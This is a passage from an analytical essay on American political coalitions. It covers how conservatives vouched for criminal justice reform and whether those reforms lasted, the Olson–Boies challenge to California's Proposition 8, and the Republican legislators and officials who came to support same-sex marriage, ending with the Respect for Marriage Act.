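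No core Republican constituency opposed the change. Prosecutors, police and prison guards often did, but they mattered less to the party than gun owners, Christian conservatives and small businesses. By contrast, the campaign for "creation care" met opposition from within the party's base when it tried to persuade evangelicals that religious duty required action on global warming. Leading conservative evangelicals fought the idea because it threatened a split with the energy companies on which Republicans relied. Creation care also had trusted evangelicals vouching for it, but others with at least as much authority vouched against it.

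The leaders also had long conservative records and old friendships in the movement, as Colson and Nolan did. None was an expert on sentencing, and they mainly worked to present the issue in terms other conservatives would accept.

Finally, the reformers were patient. When Texas passed its reforms, Colson had been at work for three decades and Julie Stewart for about fifteen years. Neither could have known at the start that crime would fall, but the reformers had arguments and allies ready when it did.

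A list drawn from one success cannot show which of the conditions were necessary. Creation care is a useful comparison, but it is only one failure, and it differed from prison reform in other ways. For example, it called for more regulation, whereas prison reform called for government to do less. Dagan and Teles think this difference is itself important, and expect transpartisan coalitions to work best on issues that campaigners can present as limits on the state, such as surveillance or military spending, and poorly on those that require new regulation, taxes or spending.

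### Has the change lasted?

Crime rose after the pandemic began in 2020, which put the reforms under strain. After police murdered George Floyd that year, some activists called for abolishing the police and prisons. Levin argues that opponents of reform used those calls to discredit far milder proposals.

States nevertheless kept passing reforms. Just Security's *Criminal Justice Reform Didn’t End — It Decentralized* describes a database, compiled at Princeton University, of at least 654 state laws from 2021 to 2025. The laws cover 16 kinds of reform, from policing to parole. States passed 96 of them in 2024 and 115 in 2025, the first year of Trump's second term.

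The increase in 2025 was a partial recovery. Based on the totals, states passed an average of about 148 laws a year from 2021 to 2023, so the 2025 figure was still more than a fifth lower. The kinds of laws were also changing. About 62% of those passed in 2025 dealt with prison conditions, supervision, release and other matters after sentencing. Oklahoma, for instance, abolished many court fees, and Alabama removed barriers to employment for people with criminal records. In these totals, such a law counts the same as a complete revision of a state's sentences, and the punitive laws that states passed in the same years are not subtracted.

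According to Just Security's figures, all 50 states passed at least one reform over the five years: 28 that lean Republican, 20 that lean Democratic and two that are evenly divided. The article presents this as proof that reform is still bipartisan, but the higher Republican count shows only that more states lean Republican. The figures for 2025 are more informative. That year, 19 of the 28 Republican-leaning states (68%) and 17 of the 20 Democratic-leaning states (85%) passed a reform. (These add up to 36 states, though the article gives a total of 35.) Most Republican-leaning states were still passing reforms, but they were less likely to do so than Democratic-leaning ones.

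The clearest reversal came in Louisiana, which passed major changes to its sentencing laws in 2017 and has since repealed many of them. Vouching had made it safe for conservatives to support shorter sentences, but it did not oblige their successors to do so. When fear of crime returned, politicians could go back to supporting longer sentences because that position had remained respectable.

Federal policy since 2025 has been mostly punitive. The Trump administration has revived the death penalty, escalated the drug war, withdrawn money from crime prevention and largely ended federal civil rights oversight of local police. But Levin, who started Right on Crime and has an interest in its survival, reports that the administration has carried out the First Step Act more energetically and that the federal prison population fell by more than 4,000 in 2025. That figure excludes people in immigration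 detention, whose numbers have grown rapidly. Still, the fall in prisoners suggests that officials can keep applying a law after its politics have changed.

Some of the old alliances also survive. The Republican senator John Cornyn and the Democrat Cory Booker have introduced a bill to shorten and simplify federal supervision after release from prison. The Fraternal Order of Police, the country's largest police organisation, supports it. ALEC adopted a Georgia law as model policy in December 2025. The law allows shorter sentences for victims of domestic violence whose crimes arose from the abuse.

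The organisations involved now cooperate more openly than they did in the 2000s. In 2024 fourteen conservative and progressive groups, including the ACLU and the organisation behind the conservative conference CPAC, spent months negotiating joint principles and settled on safety, fairness, dignity and accountability. Such general principles are easy to agree on, and negotiating a shared text is closer to ordinary bipartisanship than to the coalition that avoided even having a name. But the groups have begun to act on the principles. In March 2026 one of them helped to pass a Wisconsin law that extends Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to prisoners nearing release.

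### Long sentences for violent crime

The most serious criticism of the Texas model is that it leaves out many of the people who serve the longest terms. Madden's programmes were for people on probation or with addictions, and justice reinvestment usually focuses on low-level offenders. Dagan and Teles conceded in 2016 that the battle over very long sentences for violent crime had "yet to be fought". In her book *Caught*, the political scientist Marie Gottschalk argues that a campaign based on costs is unlikely to reduce imprisonment by much.

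The way conservatives vouched for reform may even have made this harder. They reassured colleagues that the state would reserve prison for truly dangerous people, which Schoenfeld notes reformers have said since the mid-twentieth century. A legislator who has defended a bill by saying it excludes violent offenders will find it awkward to propose releasing some of them later.

Race raises a similar problem. When Dagan and Teles wrote in 2012, African Americans made up about 40% of prisoners, three times their share of the population, and they acknowledged that conservative reformers had largely overlooked this. But they argued that arguments about cost and effectiveness had already kept many thousands of people out of prison and might lead conservatives to more radical views. As evidence, they cited conservative support for the 2010 law that narrowed the gap between federal sentences for crack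 and powder cocaine. They also quoted Mark Meckler, a founder of the Tea Party Patriots, who wrote that the country was "destroying a significant portion of our own population", especially in inner cities.

Some reforms have since reached people convicted of violent crimes. In 2025 Maryland allowed people who were between 18 and 25 when they committed their offence to ask a court to reconsider their sentence after 20 years, with some exceptions. The Georgia law on domestic abuse can also help people convicted of violence. Both laws concern prisoners with an unusual claim to sympathy, because of their youth at the time or the abuse they had suffered.

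Levin replies that gradual reform lasts longer and that no developed democracy has stopped imprisoning people for serious violence. He accepts that lengthening already long sentences brings diminishing returns, but insists that prison still prevents crimes by keeping violent people off the streets. He would put more money into solving crimes, because the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Missouri and Utah have created grants for this, and Texas has approved a programme but not yet funded it. This is a good answer to abolitionists and a sensible policy for reducing violence, but it only partly answers Gottschalk, because solving more murders does not shorten the sentences of people already in prison for murder.

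## Lending professional standing: Ted Olson, David Boies and Proposition 8

In November 2008 California voters passed Proposition 8 by 52% to 48%, amending the state constitution to define marriage as the union of a man and a woman. This ended the same-sex weddings that the state's Supreme Court had allowed in a ruling that May, after about 18,000 couples had married. The people who challenged Proposition 8 in federal court needed to persuade judges, rather than legislators as the conservatives working on prison reform had, and they wanted a conservative whom judges respected.

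### Hiring the lawyer who won Bush v. Gore

Soon after the vote, the film director Rob Reiner, a Democratic activist, and his wife Michele had lunch with two political consultants, Chad Griffin and Kristina Schake. An acquaintance, Kate Moulene, stopped at their table, and later suggested that Michele Reiner call Ted Olson, Moulene's former brother-in-law. Olson had argued Bush v. Gore, the case that settled the 2000 election, for George W. Bush, and then represented his administration before the Supreme Court as solicitor general. "Why on earth would I want to talk to him?" Michele Reiner remembered asking. The story comes from the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *An unlikely champion of same-sex marriage* (2009), a reprint of a New York Times profile by Jo Becker.

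Rob Reiner saw two advantages in hiring Olson. Olson had won 44 of the 55 cases he had argued before the Supreme Court, and the involvement of someone so conservative would present the cause "in the right kind of light". Other leading advocates could have matched his record, but very few could have changed how the cause was seen in the same way.

Griffin phoned Olson, then met him in Washington. Griffin told Talbot for *A Risky Proposal* (2010) that he was somewhat shocked to be talking to a man he had "loved to hate from a distance". Olson had already declined to defend Proposition 8, and told Reiner's group he would not be "just some hired gun".

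Clients pay lawyers to argue for them, so a lawyer's arguments are weak evidence of what he believes, but Olson's record supported his sincerity. In Reagan's Justice Department he had written a legal opinion protecting a gay prosecutor (accounts differ on whether the man faced dismissal or the loss of a promotion), and he later advised the Bush White House against a constitutional amendment defining marriage. He was a long-standing dissenter on this issue rather than a convert. Griffin set up the American Foundation for Equal Rights, which raised millions of dollars from fewer than a dozen donors and paid Olson and the other lawyers somewhat less than their usual fees.

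The organisers had recruited Olson for his effect on conservatives, but then needed someone to reassure their own side. Olson proposed adding David Boies, who had represented Al Gore in Bush v. Gore and had since become a friend. He thought a prominent liberal would balance his own reputation and calm people who wondered about his motives. At the press conference on 27 May 2009, Boies vouched for him as "committed in his heart and soul to equality", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rival lawyers team up to appeal same-sex marriage ban in federal court*.

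Olson also had no obvious personal stake. The writer Andrew Sullivan had made a conservative case for gay marriage twenty years earlier, but he admitted that his argument had sounded "unavoidably self-serving" because he was gay (Sullivan, 2010, *Ted Olson, A Conservative For Civil Rights*). Olson had no gay relatives, though he complained that liberals assumed he did and that conservatives would have forgiven him if he had.

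### Olson's argument, premise by premise

Two days before the trial opened, Newsweek published Olson's *The Conservative Case for Gay Marriage* (2010). Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Marriage makes two people think beyond their own needs, which benefits their families and communities as well as themselves.
2. Gay couples who want to marry are seeking the same commitment. Conservatives should celebrate this as evidence that their ideals are widely shared.
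3. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that marriage is a fundamental right. It rests on liberty, privacy and freedom of association, which heterosexuals do not have to themselves.
4. A state that gives some couples an officially favoured status needs powerful reasons to withhold it from others.
5. California had no such reasons. Tradition had also supported segregated schools. Procreation cannot be the test, because elderly couples and prisoners may marry, and banning gay marriage does not cause anyone else to have more children. Nobody had explained how gay couples' marriages would harm other people's.
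6. People do not choose their sexual orientation, and the Constitution lets citizens hold religious objections to homosexuality but not impose them on others by law.
7. The Supreme Court had already struck down a Colorado amendment that denied gay people protection from discrimination (*Romer v. Evans*, 1996) and a Texas law against gay sex (*Lawrence v. Texas*, 2003). Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in the Texas case, had himself asked what justification remained for refusing them marriage.

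The first two premises could persuade a conservative to vote for same-sex marriage, but a judge who is asked to overrule the voters needs the others. Olson also called California's rules irrational. The 18,000 gay couples who had married there in 2008 were still married but could not marry again if they divorced, and other gay couples could not marry at all.

The most developed philosophical reply was *What is Marriage?* (2010), by Robert George, a Princeton professor of jurisprudence, with Girgis and Anderson. It argues that marriage is a permanent and exclusive union of a man and a woman, of a kind that bearing and raising children naturally fulfils. On this "conjugal" view, Olson's second premise assumes the point in dispute, because two men or two women cannot form such a union however committed they are. An infertile man and woman can, because they still perform the behavioural part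 of reproduction. The paper also argues that the link with children helps explain why marriage requires fidelity, and that a law that dropped the link would therefore weaken marriage for everyone.

This argument answers Olson's point about elderly couples, but only for someone who already believes that marriage gets its special value from the form of a sexual act rather than from any chance of children. A secular court would have trouble explaining why the law should depend on that belief.

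Olson's critics had a stronger argument when they objected to the courts deciding the question at all. A conservative could accept his first two premises and still want voters or legislators to make the change. In The Wall Street Journal, George (2009, *Gay Marriage, Democracy, and the Courts*) pointed out that referendums and state legislatures were already settling the matter and wrote that "democracy is working". In a reply, the philosopher John Corvino reported that George considered a ruling for gay marriage a "judicial usurpation" of the people's authority (Corvino, 2009, *Robert George's Reality*).

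Olson was especially open to this criticism. The law professor Orin Kerr, in *Ted Olson, Law vs. Policy, and the Role of Courts vs. Counsel* (2009), noted that many libertarian lawyers on the right favoured same-sex marriage as policy. They were surprised because Olson had spent years ridiculing judges who read their social views into the Constitution, and now seemed to be asking judges to do the same. Kerr saw nothing improper in this, since lawyers often make arguments they would reject as judges.

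Olson replied that he wanted equal access to an existing right, not a new one. His reply works only if the right to marry already covers same-sex couples, which George denied. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2013, Scalia asked Olson when it had become unconstitutional to exclude them, and Olson asked in return when it had become unconstitutional to ban interracial marriage. Olson also told NPR that unpopular minorities need independent courts because they have less influence in elections.

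### Warnings from gay-rights lawyers

Many gay-rights lawyers thought Olson was right about the Constitution but wrong to sue. On the day he and Boies announced the case, nine organisations, including Lambda Legal, the ACLU and Freedom to Marry, were already urging Californians to go back to the voters. In a joint statement, *Why the ballot box and not the courts* (2009), they observed that the Supreme Court rarely moves far ahead of public opinion or the law in most states. It had struck down bans on interracial marriage only when few states still had them. According to Mary Bonauto, who had won the Massachusetts marriage case, 16 states had such bans in 1967, while 39 had laws against gay marriage when Olson sued.

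A defeat could also do damage beyond marriage. State judges often follow the Supreme Court's reasoning when they interpret their own constitutions, so a bad ruling might lead state courts to rule the same way. The justices might accept the claim that gay people make worse parents, which could cost some of them custody of their children. These lawyers remembered *Bowers v. Hardwick*, in which the court upheld Georgia's sodomy law in 1986. The court took 17 years to overrule that decision, and meanwhile other judges and employers treated it as permission to discriminate.

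The groups preferred a narrower suit that Bonauto's organisation, Gay & Lesbian Advocates & Defenders, had filed two months earlier. The plaintiffs were already married in Massachusetts and challenged only the federal government's refusal to recognise their marriages. A win would not require any state to change its marriage law.

Jennifer Pizer of Lambda Legal called Olson's suit "risky and premature" (quoted in NYU Law's *David Boies (LL.M. '67) joins forces with old rival Theodore Olson*, 2009). She also said that lawyers new to the issue could not easily appreciate how much resistance there was (Lambda Legal's *Olson, Boies Unite to Fight Calif. Same-Sex Marriage Ban in Federal Court*, 2009). Nan Hunter, a law professor at Georgetown, feared that the whole plan was for Olson to speak and Justice Anthony Kennedy to listen. Kennedy was part of the plan because he had written the opinions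 in the Colorado and Texas cases.

Olson's best answer to critics who said the suit was premature was that somebody would sue anyway. Any couple could find a lawyer and challenge Proposition 8, he argued, and nobody could stop that case from reaching the Supreme Court. He thought it safer for fifteen or twenty experienced lawyers with money for expert witnesses to bring the challenge. He also cited Martin Luther King's reply to people who told him to wait. The ACLU of Maine recalled that people had also called Bonauto's Massachusetts suit premature before she won it.

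Some opponents of Proposition 8 suspected that Olson might be trying to lose, so that the Supreme Court would set a lasting precedent against gay marriage. Olson said in ABA Journal's *Marriage Proposal* that in 45 years nobody had ever thought he took a case in order to fail, and that he would not have brought in Boies if he wanted to lose. The first claim was not quite true, because reformers had worried that he might hold back when he defended the McCain-Feingold campaign finance law for the government in 2003. He won that case, which was better evidence of his good faith than any assurance he could give. By January 2010, Talbot found that nobody seemed to be accusing him of trying to lose the Proposition 8 case anymore.

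Relations with the gay-rights groups stayed difficult. Three of them asked to join the suit once they saw they could not stop it. Griffin had accused established groups of trying to undermine the case, according to Prop 8 Legal Commentary (2009), and he opposed their request. Olson wanted a "unified, controlled" presentation. ABA Journal's *Why Ted Olson Agreed to Fight for Gay Marriage* reports that he and Boies also used the groups' own warnings against them. Judge Vaughn Walker kept the groups out but let the city of San Francisco join.

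### The trial and David Blankenhorn

Walker, a George H. W. Bush appointee, chose to hold a trial rather than decide the case mostly on written arguments. The trial opened on 11 January 2010, and he heard evidence for more than two weeks. The two couples testified first. Kristin Perry and Sandra Stier were raising four boys in Berkeley, and Paul Katami and Jeffrey Zarrillo had been together for almost nine years. Boies and Olson then called experts in history, psychology, economics and child development.

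The sponsors of Proposition 8 defended it because the governor and attorney general refused to. Their lawyer, Charles Cooper, was an old friend of Olson's who had succeeded him in a Reagan administration post. Cooper argued that marriage exists to channel "naturally procreative" sex into stable families. At a pretrial hearing, Walker had pressed him to explain how same-sex marriage would harm heterosexual couples, and Cooper finally said, "I don't know." Olson quoted the exchange for years. But Cooper later explained that nobody could yet know the long-term effects, and under the most lenient constitutional test, a state needs only a plausible reason for its law, not proof of harm.

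Cooper called just two witnesses. One of them, David Blankenhorn, ran the Institute for American Values, a think tank concerned with marriage and fatherhood. He described himself as a liberal Democrat, which made him a somewhat unlikely ally for Cooper's side. He testified that marriage exists chiefly to give children a bond with both of their biological parents, and that extending it to same-sex couples would weaken the institution. Under Boies's cross-examination, he agreed that marriage would probably benefit gay couples and their children. He also confirmed what he had written in his own book, that America would be more American on the day it allowed same-sex marriage.

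Walker struck down Proposition 8 on 4 August 2010. He found that it served no legitimate purpose and violated the rights to equal protection and due process. He wrote that gender "no longer forms an essential part of marriage", which First Things' *a conservative legal giant moves sex sex marriage forward* (2010) called his most radical passage. He gave Blankenhorn's opinions essentially no weight because he did not consider Blankenhorn qualified as an expert.

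Nearly two years later, in June 2012, Blankenhorn announced in The New York Times that he now accepted gay marriage. According to Weinstein's *One of the Most Prominent Marriage Equality Critics Dramatically Recants*, Blankenhorn's reasons included "the equal dignity of homosexual love" and a wish for civil relations between the two sides. The word "recants" in the headline went too far, because Blankenhorn wrote that he still believed what he had said at the trial. He had hoped for a debate about children and parenthood, but had concluded that much of the opposition came from hostility to gay people. He now wanted to work with gay couples to strengthen marriage.

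Boies's questions may have contributed to this, but Blankenhorn did not say so. He had also been talking for years with Jonathan Rauch, a gay writer who supported same-sex marriage, and in 2009 the two published a joint proposal for a compromise. Their friendship is at least as likely an explanation as Boies's questioning.

### Who had the right to appeal?

The final outcome of the case depended on standing, the rule that federal courts may decide only real disputes in which each side has something of its own at stake. To appeal, a person must show that the ruling injures her personally, for example by costing her money or ordering her to do something, and not just that she strongly disapproves of it.

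Walker ordered California officials to stop enforcing Proposition 8. They declined to appeal, so the measure's sponsors did. The federal appeals court asked California's Supreme Court whether state law let the sponsors appeal. A photo in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The time has come for marriage equality* (2012) shows Olson arguing before the state court in September 2011, while it was considering the question. The court said that sponsors could speak for California when its officials would not.

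In February 2012 the appeals court ruled for the couples by two votes to one, on a much narrower ground than Walker's. It held that California had given gay couples the right to marry and then taken it away without a legitimate reason. That reasoning would not have helped a gay couple in Texas, which had never let gay couples marry.

Olson and Cooper argued the case before the Supreme Court on 26 March 2013. The New York Times' *Good Friends, Same Party but Legal Opponents* (2013) noted that their portraits hung side by side at the Justice Department. Three months later, in *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, five of the nine justices held that the sponsors had no standing to appeal. Walker had not ordered them to do anything, and a state could not give them a personal stake by authorising them to defend its law. The appeals court should therefore not have heard their case, so the Supreme Court vacated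 its ruling and Walker's became final. Kennedy, the justice on whom Olson had counted most, dissented on standing and did not say how he would have voted on Proposition 8.

Same-sex weddings resumed in California on 28 June 2013, and both couples married that day. The decision did not change the law in any other state. According to Becker's profile, Olson had structured the suit so that the named defendants were Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger and Attorney General Jerry Brown, both of whom supported same-sex marriage. Their refusal to defend the law helped restore same-sex marriage in California, but it also prevented Olson from getting the national ruling he had sought.

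### United States v. Windsor

On the same day, the court decided *United States v. Windsor*. Edith Windsor had married Thea Spyer in Canada, and New York recognised the marriage. When Spyer died, the federal government charged Windsor $363,053 in estate tax that she would not have owed if her spouse had been a man. Her lawyer, Roberta Kaplan, challenged the part of the Defense of Marriage Act that withheld federal recognition from same-sex marriages.

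| | *Hollingsworth v. Perry* | *United States v. Windsor* |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiffs wanted | The right to marry | Federal recognition of an existing marriage |
| Who defended the law | The sponsors of Proposition 8 | Lawyers for House Republican leaders |
| Decision, by five votes to four | The sponsors could not appeal | The federal law was unconstitutional |
| Direct result | Marriage resumed in California | Married gay couples gained federal benefits |

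The Obama administration had also stopped defending the federal Defense of Marriage Act, but it kept enforcing the law and appealed when it lost. It had a financial stake in the case because it would have to refund Windsor's money if it lost again.

Kaplan won with the kind of limited claim the nine groups had recommended in 2009. Kennedy's opinion said that the federal law demeaned couples whose marriages a state had chosen to recognise. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito described a conjugal and a consent-based idea of marriage and declined to choose between them for the country. *Modern Marriage and Same-Sex Couples* points out how closely Alito followed George and his co-authors.

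From December 2013, federal judges used Kennedy's reasoning to strike down one state ban after another, though he had not ruled on state bans. The Proposition 8 case gave them much less to use. Other judges could draw on Walker's detailed findings but were not bound by them. Olson and Boies later joined one challenge to Virginia's ban while the ACLU pursued another, according to Reason's *A Conservative Case for Gay Marriage*. Bonauto was one of the lawyers who argued for the couples in *Obergefell*, the case in which the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide.

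The groups' caution looks mostly justified. Four years after they warned that the court was not ready to decide for every state, it avoided doing so. They never suffered the defeat they feared, but the court ruled only on standing, so the outcome doesn't prove that Olson would have won on the main question. He took a serious risk with other people's rights, and it allowed same-sex couples in California to marry earlier.

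### Publicity and the dispute over credit

The suit attracted attention that the gay-rights groups could not easily have bought. The morning after Walker's ruling, two MSNBC journalists questioned David Axelrod, Barack Obama's adviser, about inconsistencies in the president's position. The Advocate (2010) described this as the start of a change in which reporters began treating marriage as a test of a politician's character rather than as an election tactic. Few people could watch the trial because the Supreme Court had blocked Walker's plan to put video online. Actors re-enacted it from the transcripts, and Bill Moyers Journal (2010) showed extracts on public television.

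It is harder to say whether Olson made the cause respectable among conservatives. Steven Calabresi, a fellow leader of the Federalist Society, the network of conservative lawyers, expected that some colleagues would think less of Olson and others would reconsider the argument. When Olson spoke at a society lunch in July 2009, only one man mentioned the case to him, as a joke. Robert Bork, a close friend, could not bear to discuss it. Ed Whelan, who ran a conservative think tank, told NPR that Olson had "burned a lot of bridges". More than a hundred Republicans signed a brief supporting his side in 2013, but by then opinion was moving for many other reasons.

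Becker's book *Forcing the Spring* (2014) set off a quarrel over how much influence Griffin's team had had. She had followed the team from the inside. She opened the book with Griffin on election night in 2008 and the words "This is how a revolution begins", and compared him to Rosa Parks. Sullivan, who had praised Olson four years earlier, called the book a travesty of gay history. He and other critics objected that Becker ignored decades of work and wrote as though the cause had been languishing until Griffin arrived. They pointed to Bonauto and to Evan Wolfson, who had helped bring the Hawaii case in the 1990s and later founded Freedom to Marry. Becker answered that her book was about one group of people at an extraordinary moment and was not a history of the movement.

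That justifies her choice of subject, but not her opening. By November 2008, gay couples had been marrying in Massachusetts for more than four years, and other lawyers had already persuaded California's Supreme Court to recognise the right that Proposition 8 took away. Griffin can claim credit for recruiting Olson and for the suit that restored that right. The established groups seem to have judged him more kindly than Becker's critics judged her book. In 2012 the Human Rights Campaign, one of the nine organisations that had warned against going to federal court, made him its president.

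## Casting votes: Republican officeholders who came to support same-sex marriage

New York's legislature legalized same-sex marriage while Olson's case was still in the federal courts. In December 2009 the state Senate had rejected a same-sex marriage bill by 38 votes to 24, with every Republican voting no. On 24 June 2011 it passed one by 33 to 29. Republicans had won control of the Senate between the two votes, and The Advocate (2011) reported that no Republican-controlled chamber in any state had passed such a bill before. Four Republicans voted for the 2011 bill: James Alesi, Roy McDonald, Stephen Saland and Mark Grisanti.

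### The four votes in New York

The Senate had 62 members, so the bill needed 32 votes. Andrew Cuomo, the new Democratic governor, had 29 of the 30 Democrats after pressing three doubters into declaring their support at a press conference. The other Democrat, Rubén Díaz, was never going to agree. Cuomo therefore needed three Republicans, but he wanted a fourth so that any senator blamed for the law could say it would have passed without him. In City & State's oral history *How New York almost didn't legalize same-sex marriage* (2019), Cuomo's aide Steve Cohen recalls that the governor promised to release Saland and Grisanti from their word if anyone else backed out.

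Alesi, McDonald and Saland had all voted no in 2009. Alesi declared his support first, on 13 June, and apologised to Tom Duane, the gay senator who had introduced the bill year after year. McDonald followed a day later and said he was influenced most by local constituents who came to see him with their friends and families. Grisanti, who had joined the Senate that January, said yes, then no, then yes again within a few days. He recalled lying awake and realising that only fear of political retribution was stopping him from supporting the bill.

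The bill also needed help from Dean Skelos, the Republican majority leader, who opposed it and could have blocked a vote on it. He had said he would consider letting it reach the floor if supporters had enough votes to pass it. His colleagues argued about it in private for hours. Alesi remembered that some wanted to get the vote over with so that marriage would not be an issue in the next campaign. Gay-rights groups had prepared by hiring lobbyists to work only with Republican senators, and one large funder made sure people knew it had not opposed any of the four in the previous election.

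### The religious exemptions

Saland (2011), in *Senator Saland's Statement on Marriage Equality*, called it "imperative" that the bill contain all the necessary religious exemptions. He negotiated them with Cuomo, joined by two other Republicans, Kemp Hannon and Andrew Lanza. The text is in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the domestic relations law* (2011):

- **Weddings.** Religious bodies, charities they control and fraternal orders such as the Knights of Columbus could refuse to provide services or premises for a wedding. Nobody could sue them for refusing, and the state could not penalise them.
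- **Clergy.** The same protection covered a minister who declined to perform a marriage.
- **Jobs and housing.** Religious organisations kept their existing right to favour members of their own faith.
- **All or nothing.** If a court struck down any part of the act, the whole act would fall.

The last clause gave the law's supporters good reason not to challenge the exemptions in court, because a gay couple who sued over them and won would have ended same-sex marriage in New York.

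Supporters gave up little by accepting these terms. According to the sponsor's memorandum, federal and state law already gave religious bodies most of these freedoms. Cuomo's negotiators refused to weaken the state's ban on discrimination by businesses, so an ordinary hotel could not turn a gay couple away. Daniel O'Donnell, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, called the exemption "pretty benign" and said some Republicans wanted it as "cover" for changing their votes. Saland, by contrast, wrote that the protections went vastly beyond those in the defeated bill. Grisanti also cited the exemptions in his *Statement By Senator Grisanti Regarding his “Yes” Vote for Same Sex Marriage* (2011). But Hannon and Lanza helped negotiate the exemptions and still voted no, so the exemptions were not enough for a senator with no other reason to support the bill.

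### What the donors could and could not do

Some weeks before the vote, two of Cuomo's advisers met a group of rich Republican donors in Manhattan, including Paul Singer, a billionaire with a gay son, and the hedge fund managers Cliff Asness and Dan Loeb. According to a New York Times report quoted in The New Republic's *The Gay Marriage Vote And The Power Of Money*, the donors each wrote six-figure cheques to a lobbying effort, eventually giving it more than $1 million in total. Box Turtle Bulletin (2011), a gay-rights blog, put Singer's gift at $425,000 and quoted Asness calling himself a "small-government guy". The donors also invited Alesi to a meeting on Park Avenue and, according to a report quoted by Commonweal, told him they would eagerly support him if he backed the bill.

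Alesi said money had not motivated his vote, and an earlier vote, in 2009, had troubled him long before the meeting. The New Republic's writer saw the episode as an example of wealthy donors' excessive influence, though one with a good result.

The donors kept their promise. In the six months after the vote, McDonald raised $448,732, about 27 times what he raised in the same months of 2009. Saland raised $425,000 and Grisanti $325,000, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Money flows to GOP backers of same-sex marriage in New York*. Alesi expected to report at least $350,000. Olson was among those who gave.

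Alesi did not run again in 2012, and McDonald narrowly lost that year's Republican primary to Kathy Marchione, as The Advocate (2012) reported. Saland lost the general election to a Democrat, Terry Gipson, after a more conservative candidate drew votes from him. Grisanti kept his seat in 2012 but lost his primary two years later.

McDonald and Saland probably lost their seats because of the marriage vote, since both races were close enough for a modest number of angry voters to decide them. New York lets a candidate run on more than one party's line, and the small Conservative Party withheld its line from Republicans who had voted for the bill. Grisanti's case is less clear. Same-sex marriage was the main issue in his 2012 primary, which he won with 60% of the vote. By 2014 he had also voted for gun control, and City & State (2014) judged that this vote had likely destroyed his career.

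Money could not change who voted in Republican primaries. Siena Research Institute (2011) asked New York voters in May 2011 how a legislator's position on same-sex marriage would affect their vote. Of those who opposed same-sex marriage, 60% said they would be less likely to re-elect a legislator who supported it, while 49% of supporters said the same of a legislator who opposed it. The voters less likely to re-elect a legislator made up about a quarter of the electorate in each case, so statewide they cancelled out. But only registered Republicans could vote in McDonald's primary, and most of them opposed same-sex marriage.

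Until McDonald's defeat, campaigners could tell nervous Republicans that nobody in their party had lost a seat over a vote for same-sex marriage. Other Republicans still voted for it after he lost, including all five in Rhode Island's Senate in April 2013.

### Rob Portman and his son

In March 2013 Rob Portman of Ohio became the first sitting Republican senator to support same-sex marriage. As a congressman he had voted for the Defense of Marriage Act in 1996. He explained in The Columbus Dispatch that his son Will had come out to his parents as gay in 2011. Portman wrote that he had wrestled with his faith and found support in the Bible's themes of love and compassion. He also argued that conservatives should want gay couples to be able to make a lifelong commitment because they value personal liberty and strong families. He wanted the states to decide the question democratically, unlike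 Olson, who argued before the Supreme Court less than two weeks later.

Portman's announcement changed no law. When the Supreme Court decided *Obergefell* in June 2015, only three other Republican senators, Mark Kirk, Lisa Murkowski and Susan Collins, had publicly supported same-sex marriage. Portman suffered no visible harm, and Ohio re-elected him in 2016 with 58% of the vote. By then, though, the court had taken the decision away from legislators, so a Republican challenger had less to gain by attacking him over it.

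Liberal writers complained that Portman had changed his mind only when the law affected his own family. They argued that if senators sympathize only with groups their relatives belong to, groups that include no senator's relatives will get no help. Gay people are born into every kind of family, but few senators have a child in prison or without health insurance. Portman's endorsement was also weak evidence for the policy, because a father may well support his son's right to marry regardless of the policy's merits.

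The usual reply is that many ordinary voters changed their minds in the same way. In a March 2013 Pew Research Center survey, about a third of Americans who had come round to same-sex marriage said it was because they knew someone gay. Personal contact also mattered in New York. Grisanti said the issue began to make sense to him during a meeting of at least two hours with gay residents of Buffalo. Duane thought that Shirley Huntley, a Democratic senator, had changed her mind because she knew him.

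Contact can also teach people something relevant to the argument. Portman said his son had told him that being gay was not a choice, which was one of the factual premises of Olson's case. Portman also had conflicting interests, as a father and as an ambitious Republican whom Mitt Romney had considered as a running mate in 2012. He waited two years after learning that his son was gay before he spoke publicly. The complaint is therefore a fair criticism of his votes before 2011 and of those two years of silence, but it is no reason to think his later position was wrong.

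### The Republican brief

Ken Mehlman had more to answer for than Portman, because he had managed George W. Bush's 2004 campaign, when Bush was calling for a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage, and had then chaired the Republican National Committee. In 2010 he announced that he was gay. The Daily Beast's *Andrew Cuomo's Flawed Liberalism* names him among the Republicans Cuomo's team turned to for help in New York. In early 2013 he organised the Republican brief supporting Olson's side in the Proposition 8 case.

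The brief made much the same conservative case for marriage as Olson had, and defended the courts' authority to step in when a majority takes away a fundamental right. Its 131 signatories included Jon Huntsman, a former governor of Utah, and Meg Whitman, who had supported Proposition 8 when she ran for governor of California. Most had held senior posts in government or the party. Only two, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen of Florida and Richard Hanna of New York, were sitting members of Congress. The former officials who signed risked far less than McDonald, who had to face a primary.

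The brief probably did not influence the court, which in 2013 decided only who could appeal. Mehlman organised a similar brief for *Obergefell*, with more than 300 names, but the only Republican appointee in that majority was Anthony Kennedy, who had already written the court's main gay-rights opinions. The briefs may have done more to make support for same-sex marriage respectable within the party, though the signatures could also be a sign that it was already becoming so.

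### The Respect for Marriage Act

Republicans in Congress voted on same-sex marriage in 2022. That June the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a concurrence that the Court should also reconsider *Obergefell*. Democrats responded with the Respect for Marriage Act, which repealed the Defense of Marriage Act and required the federal government and every state to recognise a marriage that was valid where it took place. It did not require any state to issue licences to same-sex couples, which only *Obergefell* does.

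The House passed the bill in July by 267 votes to 157, with 47 Republicans in favour. In the Senate it needed 60 votes to end debate, so at least ten Republicans had to join the 50 Democrats. Portman, Collins and Thom Tillis worked with the Democrats Tammy Baldwin and Kyrsten Sinema on an amendment to win Republican votes. Under the amendment, the Act would not take away existing protections for religious liberty or any organisation's tax exemption, and would not recognise marriages of more than two people. The amendment also let religious non-profits refuse to help celebrate a wedding, in almost the same words as New York's 2011 exemption.

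Twelve Republicans voted for the amended bill, which passed the Senate by 61 to 36 on 29 November. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which had helped to finance the campaign for Proposition 8, supported the bill. Other Republicans, such as Mike Lee of Utah, thought the amendment did too little to protect religious objectors. The House then passed the bill again, but Republican support there fell to 39 votes, even though the new text gave religious groups more protection.

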